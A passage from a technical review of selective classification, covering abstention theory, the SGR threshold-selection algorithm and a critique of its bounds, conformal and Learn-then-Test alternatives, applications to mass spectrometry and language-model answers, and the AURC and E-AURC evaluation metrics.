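For some classes this is unavoidable. Suppose there are n rare inputs, and each hypothesis labels one of them +1 and everything else −1. Until the positive input appears in the training set, any rare input the learner hasn't seen could be the positive one, so a learner that must never err has to abstain on all the unseen ones. An ordinary classifier could always answer −1 and be wrong on only one rare input. El-Yaniv and Wiener use this example to prove that for some distributions, with probability at least δ, coverage is no higher than about 1 − |F|/(8m).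 The main term differs from the one in the guarantee only by a factor of about 5.5.

### Between perfect and ordinary learning

To reach points between the two ends of the curve, the classifier can answer whenever the version space agrees and, when it doesn't, answer anyway with a fixed probability α, using any hypothesis that fits. Setting α to 0 gives perfect learning and setting it to 1 gives ordinary learning. If φ₀ is the guaranteed coverage of perfect learning and φ the actual coverage, the selective risk is at most

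(1 − φ₀/φ) / (1 − φ₀) · (ln|F| + ln(2/δ)) / m

For the 1,024 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, this bound rises from zero at 92.9% coverage to 0.05% at 96% and 0.11% at full coverage.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove a lower limit on risk, which depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way, and for 1,024 hypotheses it is at most 10. If it is 10, there is a distribution for which every learning algorithm has, with probability at least 0.05, a risk of at least 0.006% at full coverage. This limit falls to zero at a coverage of 99.99%. At a coverage of 96%, for example, the two results show only that the best error rate an algorithm can guarantee for this class is between zero and 0.05%.

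### Lines, arcs and bell curves

The class of lines in the plane is infinite, so the finite bound gives no guarantee for it. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that no guarantee can hold for every distribution. Their counterexample spreads the inputs evenly over two circular arcs that bulge towards each other, with the true boundary passing between them. Because the arcs are curved, a line nearly tangent to one of them at a new point can cut off that point and leave all the training points on their correct sides. Another line between the arcs gives the new point the opposite label. The version space is therefore divided on every new input, and coverage is zero for any number of training examples. Ordinary learning works well on this problem, because any line that separates a large training set will misclassify few new points.

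The result is better when most training points don't affect the version space. El-Yaniv and Wiener measure this with the version space compression set size, n̂, which is the smallest number of training examples that produces the same version space as the full set. For the cut point, n̂ is at most 2, since only the highest −1 example and the lowest +1 example matter. For the arcs, every training point matters, so n̂ equals m.

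For linear classifiers, each point that matters is a corner of the convex hull of its class, the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points with that label. A random sample from a Gaussian distribution has few corners because most of its points lie well inside. El-Yaniv and Wiener assume that a linear boundary labels every input correctly and that the inputs, which have d features, come from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians. The learner doesn't need to know the Gaussians. Then n̂ grows no faster than (log m)ᵈ⁻¹, and for a fixed δ the perfect classifier abstains on a share of inputs that shrinks at least as fast as

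(log m)^(d²) / m

They call this a strong indication that perfect learning could be useful in applications, but the bound offers little support for that with realistic amounts of data. With five features, and ignoring constants, (log m)²⁵ is larger than m until m reaches about 10⁵².

Much of the excess comes from the method of proof, which also had to measure how complicated the region of agreement can be. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, removed the need for that second measure. The region of disagreement depends on only n̂ training points and contains none of the m, since the version space agrees on all of them. An older theorem by Littlestone and Warmuth implies that such a region is probably small. If n points determine it, its probability is at most

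(n · ln(em/n) + ln(1/δ)) / (m − n)

For the cut point with 99 examples and δ = 0.05, this limits abstention to 13%, compared with the actual average of 2%. For the Gaussian mixtures, it reduces the exponent of log m from d² to d. With five features and constants again left out, the bound becomes informative at about 330,000 examples instead of 10⁵².

Wiener and colleagues were studying active learning, in which the learner decides which labels to request. A 1994 algorithm by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner requests a label only when classifiers in the version space disagree on the input, which is exactly when the perfect classifier abstains. A learner looking for a cut point among 10,000 random inputs would need only about 18 labels, because the region of disagreement shrinks quickly.

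### Matching the best classifier when labels are noisy

A single wrong label can break the guarantee. In the four-point example, suppose the true cut point is 0.50 and noise changes the label at 0.35 to +1. Every cut point between 0.20 and 0.35 now fits, so the classifier answers +1 on everything above 0.35 and is wrong between 0.35 and 0.50. With more noise, the version space may be empty because no hypothesis fits all the examples.

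Wiener and El-Yaniv dealt with noise in *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011) and extended the theory in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (2015). "Agnostic" means that no hypothesis in the class has to be perfect. They redefine f* as the hypothesis in F with the lowest true error rate and require the selective classifier to agree with f* on every input it accepts. The classifier can still make errors, but only those that f* makes too. If the class fits the problem poorly, f* may often be wrong, and so may the accepted answers.

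The new strategy starts with f̂, the hypothesis with the fewest training errors. It keeps every hypothesis whose training error rate is within a margin of f̂'s, and answers only where all of these agree. The margin has to be wide enough for f* to be among them. For a class of VC dimension d, a standard theorem says that with high probability the training error of every hypothesis is within σ of its true error, where

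σ = 2 · √( 2 · (d · ln(2em/d) + ln(8/δ)) / m )

Write R for true error and R̂ for training error. Since f* has the lowest true error,

R̂(f*) ≤ R(f*) + σ ≤ R(f̂) + σ ≤ R̂(f̂) + 2σ

A margin of 2σ is therefore enough. When all the remaining hypotheses agree on an input, f̂ and f* agree on it too.

The margin makes the strategy abstain much more often. In the cut-point problem, suppose the true cut point is 0.5 and noise flips 10% of the labels at random. With 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, 2σ is 0.226. Moving the cut point by u raises the error rate by 0.8u, so the strategy keeps cut points up to about 0.28 away on either side and abstains on roughly 57% of inputs. Without noise, the version space would leave only 0.02% of inputs undecided. With a million noisy examples, the abstention rate falls to about 6%.

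Wiener and El-Yaniv prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier matches f* on all accepted inputs and has a coverage of at least

1 − β₁ · (4σ)^β₂ · θ

The constants β₁ and β₂ describe the noise. Any hypothesis whose error rate exceeds that of f* by r must disagree with f* on at most a share β₁ · r^β₂ of inputs. With 10% of labels flipped, β₁ is 1.25 and β₂ is 1. The disagreement coefficient θ depends on the hypothesis class and the input distribution. For all hypotheses that differ from f* on at most a share r of inputs, the region where at least one of them differs from f* has a probability of at most θ · r. For cut points, θ is 2 because the cut point can move by r in either direction. With these values, the bound guarantees 87% coverage with a million examples but gives no guarantee with 10,000.

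For linear classifiers and Gaussian mixtures, the guaranteed abstention rate falls at best like 1/√m, ignoring powers of log m, compared with 1/m without noise. The theorem also requires the condition on β₁ and β₂ to hold, and users cannot check this directly if they don't know the distribution.

Requiring all the hypotheses to agree is very cautious, so Wiener and El-Yaniv consider requiring only a large majority. That would not guarantee a match with f* on every accepted input, because if f* differs from all the others on a single rare input, any majority vote will disagree with f* there. A weighted vote can still control the average error. They cite a 2004 method by Freund, Mansour and Schapire that abstains when the vote is close and has an error rate of at most about twice that of f*.

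### The disbelief index

Wiener and El-Yaniv also adapt the test with two fits to produce a confidence score. First find f̂. Then, for a new input x, find the hypothesis with the fewest training errors among those that give x the opposite label from f̂, and call it f̃ₓ. The disbelief index is the increase in training error:

D(x) = R̂(f̃ₓ) − R̂(f̂)

If changing the label of x takes many extra training errors, the data strongly support the original answer. The classifier should abstain first on points where it takes few or none. The margin strategy is the special case that accepts x when D(x) is greater than 2σ.

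Here is an example with ten noisy training points and a single cut point:

| Input | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The best cut point is 0.50, which misclassifies two examples, at 0.25 and 0.75. For a new input at 0.60, f̂ answers +1. To answer −1, the cut point must be above 0.60, and the best such cut point makes three errors, so D is 0.1. An input at 0.70 also has a D of 0.1, because a cut point at 0.80 makes three errors. The best alternative makes four errors for an input at 0.90 and five for an input at 0.97, so their D values are 0.2 and 0.3. The formal rule would reject all four inputs, because 2σ is about 5.4 for ten examples and no difference in error rates can exceed 1. The ranking by D is still usable, although with so few examples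 there will be many ties.

The exact index takes a lot of computation because each new input needs its own fit, and with noisy labels each fit can be very hard. Without noise, fitting only requires checking whether a separating boundary exists, but with noise it requires finding the boundary with the fewest errors. No known algorithm does this efficiently for linear classifiers in general. Wiener and El-Yaniv cite proofs that even approximate solutions can be infeasible to compute.

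They therefore approximate the index with support vector machines that penalise training errors heavily. To force the opposite label on x, they add x to the training set with that label and give it ten times the weight of all the other examples combined. Because the index varies a lot from one training sample to another, they calculate it on 11 random resamples of the training set and take the median. Ranking 200 test inputs takes 2,200 extra fits. If two inputs tie, the one farther from the decision boundary ranks higher.

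They compared this score with plain distance from the boundary on six medical datasets, averaging over 500 random splits with 100 training examples each. With linear classifiers, the disbelief index gave a clearly better risk-coverage curve on five datasets and a similar one on the sixth, a small hepatitis dataset. On the Pima diabetes data, rejecting more inputs by the disbelief index lowered the error rate steadily to zero, while rejecting by distance never brought it below 8%. Some of the gain could come from the resampling, since the description of the distance method mentions only a single classifier trained on the full training set.

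The two scores also rank inputs differently in principle. Distance depends only on where the boundary is, while the disbelief index also depends on how many training points lie nearby, because changing the label of an input in a crowded region usually means misclassifying its neighbours too. Refitting the model for every new input was feasible with 100 training examples but would be far too slow for a deep network. Geifman and El-Yaniv later took the trained network as given and looked for a threshold on its confidence.

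## 2017: Choosing a threshold that guarantees an error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method needs a trained classifier f, a confidence function κ and a labelled sample that the network did not see in training. It looks for the threshold with the largest coverage at which selective risk stays within a target r*. As in El-Yaniv and Wiener's theory, a small probability δ allows for an unlucky sample:

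Pr{ R(f, g) > r* } < δ

If many users repeated the procedure with fresh samples, fewer than a share δ of them would get a threshold that is too lenient.

Choosing the largest coverage at which the sample error rate is within the target does not guarantee that the error rate on new data will be, because this method favours thresholds where the sample happens to contain few errors. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested it on simulated detectors that were wrong on 10%, 30% or 50% of inputs, with 200 labelled points and a target of 5%. On fresh data, the error rate among accepted inputs exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials.

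### Searching by halves

Geifman and El-Yaniv call their algorithm SGR, for "selection with guaranteed risk". It works as follows:

1. Sort the m labelled examples by confidence.
2. Put the threshold at the middle example, so that the model answers on the more confident half.
3. Count the errors among the accepted examples and calculate an upper bound b on the true selective risk.
4. If b is below r*, move the threshold halfway towards full coverage. Otherwise, move it halfway towards accepting nothing.
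5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, halving the remaining range each time, until the search has tried ⌈log₂ m⌉ thresholds. Return the last one with its bound.

The bound comes from the binomial distribution. Suppose the model accepts n examples and gets e of them wrong. If its true risk were b, the probability of seeing e errors or fewer would be the left-hand side of

Σⱼ₌₀ᵉ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′

The upper bound is the value of b that solves this equation. If the true risk were higher, the probability of seeing so few errors would be below δ′. This is called the Clopper–Pearson bound. Geifman and El-Yaniv take it from a 1992 paper by Gascuel and Caraux and stress that it is the tightest possible in this setting.

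Each bound has some chance of being wrong. SGR divides δ by the number of steps and computes each bound with δ′ = δ/⌈log₂ m⌉, so that these chances add up to at most δ.

With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.001, there are 13 steps and δ′ is about 0.000077. If the model makes no errors on the accepted examples, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ′. Certifying a risk of 1% then takes ln(13,000)/−ln(0.99), or 943 accepted examples. With five errors, it takes about 2,000. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound that many proofs use, would require about 47,000 examples even with no errors.

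The first three steps of a search with a target of 1% might look like this:

| Step | Accepted examples | Errors | Observed risk | Upper bound | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 2 | 0.08% | 0.57% | accept more |
| 2 | 3,750 | 24 | 0.64% | 1.29% | accept fewer |
| 3 | 3,125 | 10 | 0.32% | 0.90% | accept more |

At step 2, the observed risk is within the target but the upper bound is not, so SGR rejects a threshold that the shortcut would have accepted. The last threshold SGR tries may also fail, so users should compare the returned bound with r* or keep the last threshold that passed.

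### Results with softmax response

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on three sets of photographs, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). They trained VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, on each CIFAR set and used pretrained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. They split each validation set in half at random, chose the threshold on one half and measured risk and coverage on the other. Each half had about 5,000 images for CIFAR and 25,000 for ImageNet, and δ was 0.001 throughout.

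They first compared two confidence functions, the softmax response and Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani had proposed in 2016. Dropout switches off random units of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, running the same image through the network many times and measuring how much the output for the most probable class varies. Less variation means higher confidence.

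On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the risk-coverage curves for softmax response and dropout were nearly identical. On ImageNet, softmax response was clearly better. At 60% coverage, its error rate was 10%, compared with more than 20% for dropout. It also takes less compute, since it needs only one run per image. The SGR experiments all used softmax response.

On CIFAR-10, the network was right on 93.5% of images when it answered every time. With a target risk of 1%, SGR chose a threshold with 78.6% coverage and 0.92% risk on the test half. The ImageNet experiments also used top-5 error, which counts a prediction as wrong only if the true class is not among the network's five most probable classes. With a 2% target, ResNet-50's coverage was 59.4% for top-5 error and 25.9% when its first choice had to be right.

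The table gives some of the results. Its last column comes from applying the binomial equation to the error counts on the half that SGR used to choose the threshold.

| Task and network | Target risk | Test coverage | Test risk | Printed bound | Bound from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% | 0.99% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% | 4.91% | 5.8% |
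| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.87% | 1.97% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 10% | 59.5% | 9.38% | 9.98% | 11.5% |
| ImageNet top-1, ResNet-50 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% | 1.99% | 2.3% |
| ImageNet top-5, ResNet-50 | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% | 2.00% | 2.3% |

### Bounds that are too low

The printed bounds do not follow from the paper's lemma. In the first row, SGR accepted 3,911 of the 5,000 images in the selection half, and the network got 31 of them wrong. The lemma's equation then gives a bound of 1.48%, but the printed bound is 0.99%. Even without dividing δ by 13, the bound would be 1.34%. If the true risk were exactly 1%, a sample of this size would contain 31 errors or fewer about 11% of the time, far more often than the 0.1% that a confidence of 99.9% allows. With 31 errors, certifying a risk of 1% would take about 5,800 accepted images, more than the whole sample.

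The code that Geifman and El-Yaniv released would give the correct 1.48%, so it does not explain the difference. It searches for b between the observed risk r̂ and 1, and stops when the binomial probability is within 0.0000001 of δ′. All 38 bounds in the paper's tables equal r̂ + (1 − r̂)/2ʲ for some whole number j from 6 to 9. A search that starts at 1 and repeatedly halves its distance to r̂ passes through these values. An earlier version of the code may have stopped this search in the wrong place, though nothing in the paper or the released code confirms it.

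The test risk is below the printed bound in all 38 rows, but this is weak evidence that the bounds are valid. Rows for the same network use the same images, and the test risks are estimates. In the first row, the network made 36 errors on 3,928 accepted test images, which is compatible with a true risk of up to about 1.3%.

The mistake affects the reported numbers but not the idea of the algorithm. A correct calculation would lower the coverage for the same guarantee. For top-5 error on ImageNet with ResNet-50, the equation gives a bound of 1.2% at 38% coverage and 2.3% at 59%. Interpolating between the two suggests that a real 2% guarantee would have left about 54% coverage. The abstract's claim of guaranteed 2% error at almost 60% coverage is too generous.

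### Thresholds chosen after seeing labels

A separate problem is that the proof sketch treats all 13 of SGR's thresholds as if they were fixed, and adds up 13 failure probabilities. The binomial bound holds for a threshold chosen without looking at the labels. SGR's first threshold meets this condition because it comes from the middle of the ranking, but each later one depends on the errors already counted. A search over 5,000 examples could end at any of thousands of thresholds, and chance patterns in the labels can influence which ones it tests.

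The guarantee for r* still holds if the true risk never falls as coverage grows and the possible thresholds come from a list fixed in advance. A threshold is unsafe if its true risk is above r*. If the search rejects a safe threshold, it moves to lower coverage, where every threshold is safe. It can therefore return an unsafe threshold only if every decision was correct until it first accepted an unsafe threshold by mistake. The sequence of correct decisions is the same for every sample and visits at most 13 thresholds, so dividing δ by 13 is enough, provided that the returned threshold passed its test.

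SGR doesn't quite meet the second condition because it takes its thresholds from the scores of the labelled sample. A user also can't be certain that the first condition holds. The error rate can be higher among the predictions with the highest confidence scores than among those with slightly lower scores, for example if a network gives very high scores to its predictions of one class and those predictions are often wrong.

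It is safer to divide δ by the number of all possible thresholds, as Zhou and Wang do. The bounds then hold at all thresholds together, whichever one the search picks. For 5,000 examples, δ′ falls to 0.0000002, but the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ′. Certifying a 1% error rate takes 1,535 accepted examples without an error instead of 943. For the 31 errors in 3,911, the bound rises from 1.5% to 1.8%.

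### Learn then Test and conformal risk control

Learn then Test, a method by Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and three colleagues, chooses a threshold through a series of statistical tests. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the true risk is above r*. The p-value is the probability of seeing as few errors as were observed, or fewer, if the risk were exactly r*. After correcting for the number of tests, the method returns every threshold for which it rejects the hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these thresholds have a true risk of at most r*, so the user can take the one with the highest coverage. The guarantee does not require the risk to rise steadily with coverage.

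The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates. Fixed-sequence testing can be less conservative. It tests the thresholds in an order set in advance, for example from strict to lenient, each at the full δ, and stops at the first one that fails. To approve any unsafe threshold, it must first approve the earliest unsafe one in the order. The probability of that single wrong approval is at most δ, so no division is needed. In the running example, certifying a 1% error rate takes 688 accepted examples without an error. One unlucky failure early in the order ends the search, so it makes sense to start with a threshold that accepts well over 688 examples.

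The method applies to any risk for which a valid p-value exists. MAPIE, an open-source library, uses it to control precision, the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are right. Like selective accuracy, precision has a denominator that changes with the threshold.

Conformal risk control, by Angelopoulos, Bates and others, makes a weaker promise in exchange for more coverage. It requires a loss that can only fall as the threshold becomes stricter. Selective risk does not qualify, because rejecting a right answer raises it. A loss of 1 for an input that the model both accepts and gets wrong does qualify. Its average is the share of all inputs answered wrongly, Chow's E. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n labelled examples, the method picks the most lenient threshold that satisfies

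(total loss on the sample + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ r*

With 5,000 examples and a target of 1%, the model may make up to 49 errors on the accepted ones. The guarantee is then that the expected share of wrong answers among all inputs, averaged over samples, is at most 1%. A particular sample may lead to a threshold with a higher share, and no δ limits how often this happens. At 50% coverage, a 1% share of all inputs is a selective risk of 2%. Zhou and Wang group conformal risk control with methods that limit selective risk with probability 1 − δ, but its basic form doesn't do this.

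Abstention can also come before a conformal method. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels instead of one, and these sets are often too large to be useful. In *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Xu, Guo and Wei (2025) address this by first selecting the inputs on which the model is confident and making predictions only for those.

### Identifying molecules from mass spectra

SGR is still in use. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) applies it to tandem mass spectrometry, which breaks molecules into fragments and records the fragments' masses. A neural network compares the resulting spectrum with up to 256 candidate molecules from chemical databases and ranks the candidates. The loss is 1 if the true molecule is not among the first K candidates. The paper's stronger model, an average of five transformer networks, ranked the true molecule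 first for 17% of the test spectra and among the first 20 for 57%.

They split the test spectra into two halves, chose thresholds on one half with δ = 0.001 and measured the results on the other:

| Target risk | Coverage, K = 1 | Risk, K = 1 | Coverage, K = 20 | Risk, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | – | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 13.1% | 42.5% | 17.4% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 24.5% | 64.9% | 28.0% |
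| 50% | 18.3% | 47.6% | almost 100% | 42.8% |

The risk on the second half was below the target at every setting where SGR found a threshold. Unlike in the 2017 tables, the gaps between risk and target were also about as wide as the binomial equation requires. At a target of 10% with K = 20, the model accepted about 1,360 spectra in the second half and missed the true molecule for 6.7% of them. For a sample of that size and error rate, the equation gives a bound of 9.7%.

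A weak model must abstain on most inputs to meet a guaranteed error rate. When the first candidate must be right and the user tolerates one error in five, about 95% of the spectra go to an expert. The model's first candidate is right for only 17% of spectra, so even a perfect ranking of right and wrong predictions would leave most of them to the expert.

The guarantee also requires the sample and the later inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. This holds, for example, if all of them are independent draws from one distribution. The test set has about six spectra per molecule, so splitting it by spectrum would put many molecules in both halves, and the second half would not test how the threshold works on new molecules. The benchmark always includes the true molecule among the candidates, but in a laboratory the molecule may be missing from the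 database. Every answer is then wrong, and the bound doesn't cover such inputs. Jürgens and colleagues name this as an important open problem.

### Answers from language models

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses the same binomial bound to decide which of a language model's answers to release. Its confidence score is based on semantic entropy. The model answers each question ten times, and the score is high if the answers agree in meaning. The method then uses a labelled set of questions to choose the threshold.

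Their theorem assumes K thresholds fixed in advance and calculates each bound with δ/K, which is valid. But the algorithm they ran goes through the scores of all the labelled questions, calculates every bound with the full δ, and keeps the most lenient threshold that passes. They justify not dividing δ by calling the procedure fixed-sequence testing, but that method stops at the first failure, while their algorithm continues. It therefore has many chances to accept an unsafe threshold, and neither their theorem nor the argument for fixed-sequence testing covers it.

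They tested seven openly available models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on two question sets, CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) and TriviaQA (free answers), each over 100 random splits. On TriviaQA, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had an error rate of 8.8% when it answered everything. With a target of 5%, it answered 62% of the questions with an average error rate of 4.0%. The 3-billion-parameter version had an error rate of 16.3% when it answered everything. With the same 5% target, the algorithm found no threshold in 34 of the 100 splits, and in the others the model answered 24% of the questions on average.

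Most of the average error rates are below the target, but the guarantee limits how often a single threshold's error rate exceeds it. On CommonsenseQA with a target of 10%, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 averaged a 9.2% error rate, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. If the results are roughly normally distributed, about one split in eight exceeded 10%, although part of the spread comes from chance variation in the test half.

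In two cases, even the average error rate was above the target. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, with a target of 5%, the procedure found a threshold in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average error rate in those was 5.5%. For Vicuna-7B on TriviaQA, it found one in a single split, with an error rate of 5.7%. Correcting for the number of thresholds would make such cases rarer but would not remove their cause. The guarantee limits how often the procedure returns an unsafe threshold across all samples, including those for which it returns none. If it almost never finds a threshold, the few samples for which it does are likely to be ones where the measured error happened to be low. A user who gets a threshold after many failed attempts should therefore not assume that it is safe with probability 1 − δ.

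The guarantee also depends on how answers are labeled. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou count an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer, measured automatically, is at least 0.6. A false answer that is similar enough to the reference therefore doesn't count toward the error rate that the guarantee bounds.

### When the data change

All these methods assume that later inputs resemble the labelled sample. Suppose half of the accepted inputs in the sample are easy, with a risk of 0.5%, and half are hard, with a risk of 1.5%, so the selective risk is 1%. If users later submit only hard inputs, the selective risk rises to 1.5% at the same threshold, and no bound calculated from the original sample could reveal the increase.

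Zhou and Wang measured this effect with simulated data from six groups that differed in their error rates and in how well the score identified errors. In one set of trials, they mixed all six groups in both the labelled sample and the test data. In the other, they chose the threshold on three groups and tested it on the other three. They set δ to 0.1, so up to 10% of trials may exceed the target. The results for the Clopper–Pearson bound were:

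| Target risk | Above target, groups mixed | Above target, new groups | New groups, strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |

The bound and the simulated groups were the same in both sets of trials, so the new groups must have caused the difference. To fix this, Zhou and Wang calculated a separate threshold for each of the three known groups and used the strictest one (last column). This brought the failures back below 10%, but at a 10% target, coverage fell from 62% to 2%. There is also no proof that the method works for an unseen group, which may be harder than all the known ones.

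The effect on real data varied. For a detector of AI-generated images, they chose the threshold using real photographs and images from four generators, then tested it on three other generators. At a target of 20%, the share of trials above the target rose from 0% to 6%, still within the permitted 10%. No trial exceeded the target when the test set included at most one of the three hardest generators, but every trial did when it included all three. For detectors that identify faulty machines by sound, with a target of 40%, the share rose from at most 2% to between 18% and 26% for three of the four scores they tried. With one of these scores, 63% of trials exceeded the target when valves were among the new machines, and none did when they were not.

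## 2018: One number for the whole risk-coverage curve

SGR needs a target risk, which the user of a particular system can usually name. A researcher comparing two confidence functions often has no such target, and if the functions' risk-coverage curves cross, which function is better depends on the threshold. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) proposed a measure that uses every threshold.

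Geifman and colleagues noted that researchers had not agreed on how to evaluate confidence functions. Some used measures that also depend on calibration, such as the Brier score (the mean squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome). They wanted to judge only the ranking, because effective methods for calibrating a ranked score already existed.

### Averaging over every threshold

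The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, is the average selective risk over all thresholds. Take n labelled examples that the network did not see in training and sort them by confidence. If r̂ₖ is the share of errors among the k most confident predictions, then

AURC = (1/n) Σₖ₌₁ⁿ r̂ₖ

For the ten predictions in the first section, this is the average of the last column of the table:

(0 + 0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.17 + 0.14 + 0.25 + 0.22 + 0.30) / 10 = 0.153

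*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives the equivalent definition for a whole population of inputs. AURC is the average selective risk when the threshold is set at the score of a randomly drawn input. It is therefore the expected risk if a user is equally likely to need any coverage.

The formula assumes that no two scores are equal. When scores are tied, the result can depend on the order in which a program lists them. If all ten predictions have a confidence of 0.7, AURC should be 0.30, because the accepted predictions are a random selection at any coverage. A program that lists the right predictions first would report 0.065, and one that lists the wrong ones first would report 0.63. Averaging over all orders within each tied group avoids the problem. With this averaging, the histogram binning that reduced ECE to zero in the first section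 raises AURC from 0.153 to 0.235.

### Subtracting the unavoidable part

Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero if the model makes errors, because full coverage includes those errors. In the example, ranking the seven correct predictions first gives selective risks of 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10 at the last three thresholds, and an AURC of 0.065.

For a large sample, an integral can replace the sum. Let r be the error rate. Under the best ranking, selective risk is zero up to a coverage of 1 − r. At a higher coverage c, the accepted predictions include all the right ones, so the share of right answers among them is (1 − r)/c. The lowest possible AURC is therefore

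AURC* = ∫ from 1 − r to 1 of (1 − (1 − r)/c) dc = r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

With r = 0.3, the formula gives 0.050, not 0.065, because ten examples are too few for the approximation to be accurate. The gap is roughly r/(2n), which soon becomes negligible as n grows. For a network tested on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, Geifman and colleagues report 0.04802 for the sum and 0.04800 for the integral. When r is small, the formula is close to r²/2, so halving the error rate cuts the unavoidable area to about a quarter.

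They define the excess AURC, or E-AURC, as the difference:

E-AURC = AURC − AURC*

For the ten predictions it is 0.153 − 0.065 = 0.088, and for a perfect ranking it is zero.

Subtracting AURC* reverses the order of the two stock-market models from the first section. Model A, whose confidence is constant, has an AURC of 0.05. Model B ranks perfectly but is right only 40% of the time, so its AURC is worse, at 0.23 by the formula (Galil and colleagues print 0.12). But B has the better E-AURC, at zero compared with 0.049 for A.

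### Easy images late in training

Geifman and colleagues used E-AURC to study how confidence develops during training. They trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-100 for 250 epochs (passes through the training set) and saved a snapshot after each one. The final network made all the predictions, and the snapshots supplied only confidence scores. A snapshot's score for an image was the probability it gave to the class the final network predicted.

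The network learned the easy images early. By about epoch 25 it correctly classified the 100 images with the highest final confidence, and its confidence in them levelled off around epoch 80. Its confidence in the 100 lowest-confidence images was still rising at the end of training.

They then split the 10,000 test images into a more confident and a less confident half and calculated E-AURC for each half at every epoch. The ranking in the less confident half improved throughout training and was best in the final network. In the more confident half, which matters most to a user who wants very few errors, the ranking improved until about epoch 130 and then got worse, so that the final network was among the worst.

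They attribute the decline to the optimiser, which works mainly on the hard examples once the easy ones have a low loss. Its changes to the weights then disturb the confidence scores of the easy examples. They compare this with overfitting, in which further training makes a network worse on new data. The curves fit this explanation, but the paper doesn't test it directly. It shows the curves only for CIFAR-100 and mentions similar behaviour on the other datasets.

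### Scoring with saved snapshots

If different snapshots rank different images best, a method can choose among them. Pointwise early stopping, the more elaborate of the paper's two methods, does so with an extra labelled set:

1. Take the third of the labelled examples with the lowest confidence.
2. Find the snapshot that ranks these examples best by E-AURC. Save it, together with the highest score it gives to any of them.
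3. Remove these examples and repeat with the rest.

For a new input, the method goes through the groups from least to most confident and stops at the first one whose snapshot gives the input a score no higher than the saved score. The input's confidence is the group's number plus the snapshot's score, so every input in a later group ranks above every input in an earlier one.

Compared with the final network's softmax response, this lowered E-AURC by 18% on CIFAR-100, 9% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 6% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet, averaged over ten random splits of the labelled data. But training the method takes a lot of computation. With Monte Carlo dropout as the confidence function, it would take 175 million runs of the network on CIFAR-100.

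The less demanding method, averaged early stopping, needs no extra labels. It averages the confidence scores from k snapshots of the network, evenly spaced from 40% of the way through training to the end. An image that the network learned early gets a high score from nearly every snapshot, so its average is higher than that of an image learned late.

Geifman and colleagues applied it to softmax response, Monte Carlo dropout and two other confidence functions. One, a nearest-neighbour score, compares an image's internal representation in the network with those of other images. The other, an ensemble, averages the softmax outputs of several separately trained networks. The table shows E-AURC, multiplied by 1,000, before and after averaging over 30 snapshots.

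| Confidence function | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 4.78 → 4.49 | 4.24 → 3.77 | 50.97 → 39.90 | 99.68 → 96.09 |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.10 → 4.70 | 10.08 → 7.81 | 45.56 → 35.53 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 5.03 → 4.99 | 4.53 → 3.81 | 47.68 → 46.56 | – |
| Ensemble | 3.74 → 3.50 | 3.69 → 3.55 | 34.73 → 30.72 | 90.95 → 88.84 |

All 14 values fell. The method improved the result in 39 of the 42 comparisons across 10, 30 and 50 snapshots. The three failures all used 10 snapshots, and two of them were with dropout.

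The percentages can make the gains look larger than they are. The predictions don't change, so AURC falls by the same absolute amount as E-AURC. For softmax response on CIFAR-100, the 22% reduction lowers the average selective risk by 1.1 percentage points, from a little under 10%. The 6% reduction on CIFAR-10 lowers it by 0.03 points. The results for averaging have no margins of error, so the smallest gains, such as dropout's on CIFAR-10, may be due to chance.

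On CIFAR-100, nearest neighbours with snapshots came close to a plain ensemble (35.53 against 34.73) and required training only one network. But the user has to store 30 snapshots of that network and run each new image through all of them.

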